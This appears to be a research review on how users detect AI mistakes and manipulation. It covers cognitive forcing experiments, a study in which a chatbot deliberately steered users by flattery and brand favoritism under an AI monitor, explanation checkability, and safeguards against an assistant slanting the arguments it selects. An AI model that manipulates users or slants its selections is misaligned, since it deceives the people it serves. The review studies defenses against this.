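Weak evidence suggests that people are best at noticing wrong answers when the answers are of medium length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge AI-written answers to critical thinking questions. They noticed an estimated 54% of wrong answers of medium length, 25% of short ones and 31% of long ones. Short answers may give people too little to check, and long ones may tire them. But the longest answer was only 150 words, and just seven of the fifteen answers were wrong, so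 two or three unusually easy questions could have produced the whole pattern.

### Asking for the user's judgment first

If people accept whatever an assistant tells them, the assistant could make them commit to an answer before it gives its own. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people stop and think before they act.

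The best-known experiment is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait thirty seconds. These three requirements worked about equally well, so the table combines them. It shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

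| Condition | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing helped people catch some of the AI's mistakes, but on meals the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. It barely changed their overall accuracy, so they must have done slightly worse on meals the AI got right. The figures imply their accuracy on those fell from about 72% to 67%.

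Forcing users to answer first may therefore make them less accurate when the AI is good. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower their overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. On these numbers, it improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. That threshold is rough, but an assistant with a strong record on some kind of question probably shouldn't make users answer first just to improve their accuracy. It might still do so occasionally to keep them in practice.

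Later trials have been less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them, favoring a brand or slipping in something they hadn't asked for. For some participants, a separate AI monitored the conversation and gave warnings through a cartoon dog.

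Without the monitor, people followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time. Brief warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the others. Teaching people about the tricks beforehand produced no clear reduction. With only thirty people in each group, the study was too small to rule out that written replies help a little, but it gives no reason to require them.

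The warnings worked even though they didn't make people better at pointing out the manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged any of it. An assistant that tests its warnings by asking users whether they noticed anything may therefore wrongly conclude that the warnings failed.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, in which three kinds of forcing failed to stop 373 people from following biased AI advice about psychiatric patients. People who dislike effortful thinking benefited least. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes the same difference in earlier work, so forcing may be least helpful to the people who accept AI answers most readily. It can also backfire. *Who Does What?* mentions doctors who get so many alerts that they start ignoring them.

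Changing the form of the advice may work better than making people think harder. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. An AI biased against African-American and Muslim men swayed both groups when it recommended what to do. When its flags only described the situation, both groups kept making the unbiased decisions they had made without it. An assistant could similarly report that a user's water contains twice as much of a chemical as it did last year, and let the user decide whether to buy a filter.

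### When an explanation is worth checking

In most early experiments, giving people explanations to help them catch an AI's mistakes didn't reduce their overreliance on it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is because checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task. People willing to do that much work could have done the task without the AI, and the rest would accept its answer with or without an explanation.

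In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI suggested which of four exits was the real one. Sometimes it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve but where a colored line was still easy to follow, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the highlighted route. Written directions such as "left, up, right" helped less, because they took more work to check. People also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them more money.

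A link to a source is likewise useful only to the extent that it saves the user from searching. Suppose an assistant claims that the school survey covered only one year. If the link opens a forty-page report at the title page, checking the claim might take ten minutes, and few people will bother. If it opens the report at the right sentence and highlights it, checking takes ten seconds.

Mistakes also have to be visible for checking to be easy. The flaws in a bad argument about water are rarely as obvious as a route that goes through a wall. An explanation that people can't check may only reassure them. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that explanations led users to overestimate how accurate the AI was.

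Important omissions are the hardest errors to detect in a summary, because the user has to read everything that was left out, which is the task they wanted to avoid. Linking each sentence in the summary to its source doesn't help, because a missing argument has no sentence to link from.

### Forethought's proposals

Several tools in Forethought's *Design Sketches* aim to make checking cheaper. The most relevant here is rhetoric highlighting, which would work roughly as follows:

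1. Software splits an article into claims, including those it only implies.
2. It finds the passages that the article cites, along with other background.
3. It looks for problems such as selective quotation, hidden assumptions and emotionally loaded language.
4. It estimates how serious each problem is.
5. It underlines the ones most worth the reader's attention, with a one-line explanation of each.

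When Forethought published the sketch in December 2025, early versions of the detection software existed, but no one had finished a reading tool. Forethought estimated that an hour's reading would require about three million tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for). At the time, this would have cost at least a dollar and possibly hundreds, which is too much for most people but very little for an article with thousands of readers.

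Whether highlighting flaws in an article makes readers' beliefs more accurate is untested. The nearest thing to a test is the warnings in *AI Watchdog*, but those were about a chatbot's tricks. Highlighting also brings back the selection problem, because a tool that flags nine of ten flaws in one side's articles and five of ten in the other's will mislead readers even if every flag is correct. Readers may also assume that anything without a flag is sound. Le Leu raises a similar worry about fact-checking labels on social media. A tester could look for bias by swapping the two sides in an article and checking whether the tool still flags the same flaws.

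Forethought's provenance tracing would follow each claim back through its citations to the original data and detect sources that only cite each other. This might be the most valuable tool for the water dispute. A more modest version is a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it and shows the two texts side by side. Both would make checking much easier, but no trial of either seems to have measured readers' accuracy.

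Reliability tracking would score public figures on whether their past factual claims, predictions and promises held up. Forethought mentions early prototypes, but users who overlook bad advice a chatbot gave them a few minutes earlier may overlook a score too. In "pedantic mode", an assistant would avoid any statement that a careful reader could take to mean something false. This could prevent the overgeneralizations that Peters and Chin-Yee found, though nobody has shown that people would put up with the extra qualifications.

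### Catching a slanted selection

If an assistant reads 200 arguments of 500 words each and shows the user 20 of them, shortened to 100 words apiece, the user needs a little over eight minutes to read them. Several methods can guard against a slanted selection, and they differ greatly in how much time they add.

| Remedy | Extra time for the user | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed assistants each name five omissions | About 4 minutes | Anything both overlook |
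| The assistant publishes its selection rule | Half a minute | A bad rule, or failure to follow it |
| The user reads 14 omitted arguments picked at random | About 29 minutes | A single decisive argument |
| A thousand users each read one omitted argument | About 2 minutes each | Arguments the assistant never found |
| The user sets the priorities | A minute or two | Whatever the user doesn't care about |

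(The times are for reading only, at Brysbaert's average speed, except for the last, which is a guess.)

Using two assistants that argue opposite sides is the best way to find one crucial omission, because each is tasked with finding whatever weakens the other's case. Debate has helped people judge short arguments, but nobody has tested this use of it. The two assistants should come from different companies if possible. Even then, they can make a lopsided case look balanced, because an assistant asked for five omissions will find five even if they are trivial. Each should be allowed to report that it found none worth the user's time.

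A published rule is quick to read but hard for a user to evaluate, since both rules in the water example sounded fair. It is more useful to outside testers, who can run it on the same arguments and check whether they get the same twenty. Forethought wants tools that outsiders can inspect in this way, partly because of a risk that its *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls trust lock-in. People may come to rely on an early tool that doesn't deserve their trust, and the tool may then keep recommending itself over better ones. Outsiders should also be able to inspect any AI that monitors the assistant, because a company with bad motives could use something like Poonsiriwong and colleagues' cartoon dog to steer people, as they point out.

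Random audits are good at catching a broad slant, but they can easily miss a single wrongful omission. If a fifth of the 180 omitted arguments deserved a place, a random sample of fourteen would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only one deserved a place, the chance would be 8%. But many people are likely to ask about the same controversy, so they can share the work. If a thousand users each read one omitted argument, each argument gets between five and six readers on average, and someone will probably find even a single one that was wrongly omitted. The users would have to judge independently and report honestly, and someone other than the assistant's developer should count the reports.

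Letting users set the priorities suits questions of value. A parent may care most about small risks to children, and someone on a low income about the cost of new pipes. It is riskier on questions of fact, because people may ask for the kind of evidence that supports what they already think. Someone who distrusts animal experiments because they tend to find harm will give them low priority and so see less evidence of harm.

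An assistant could reduce this risk by running several reasonable selection rules and reporting whether they lead to the same conclusion, which would take the user only a few seconds. For the ten arguments about the water, it would report that the strongest arguments from each side, taken together, suggest harm, that the recent ones suggest no harm, and that all ten together lean slightly toward no harm. The user would then know not to trust any short selection on this question, and could decide whether the answer matters enough to read all ten.
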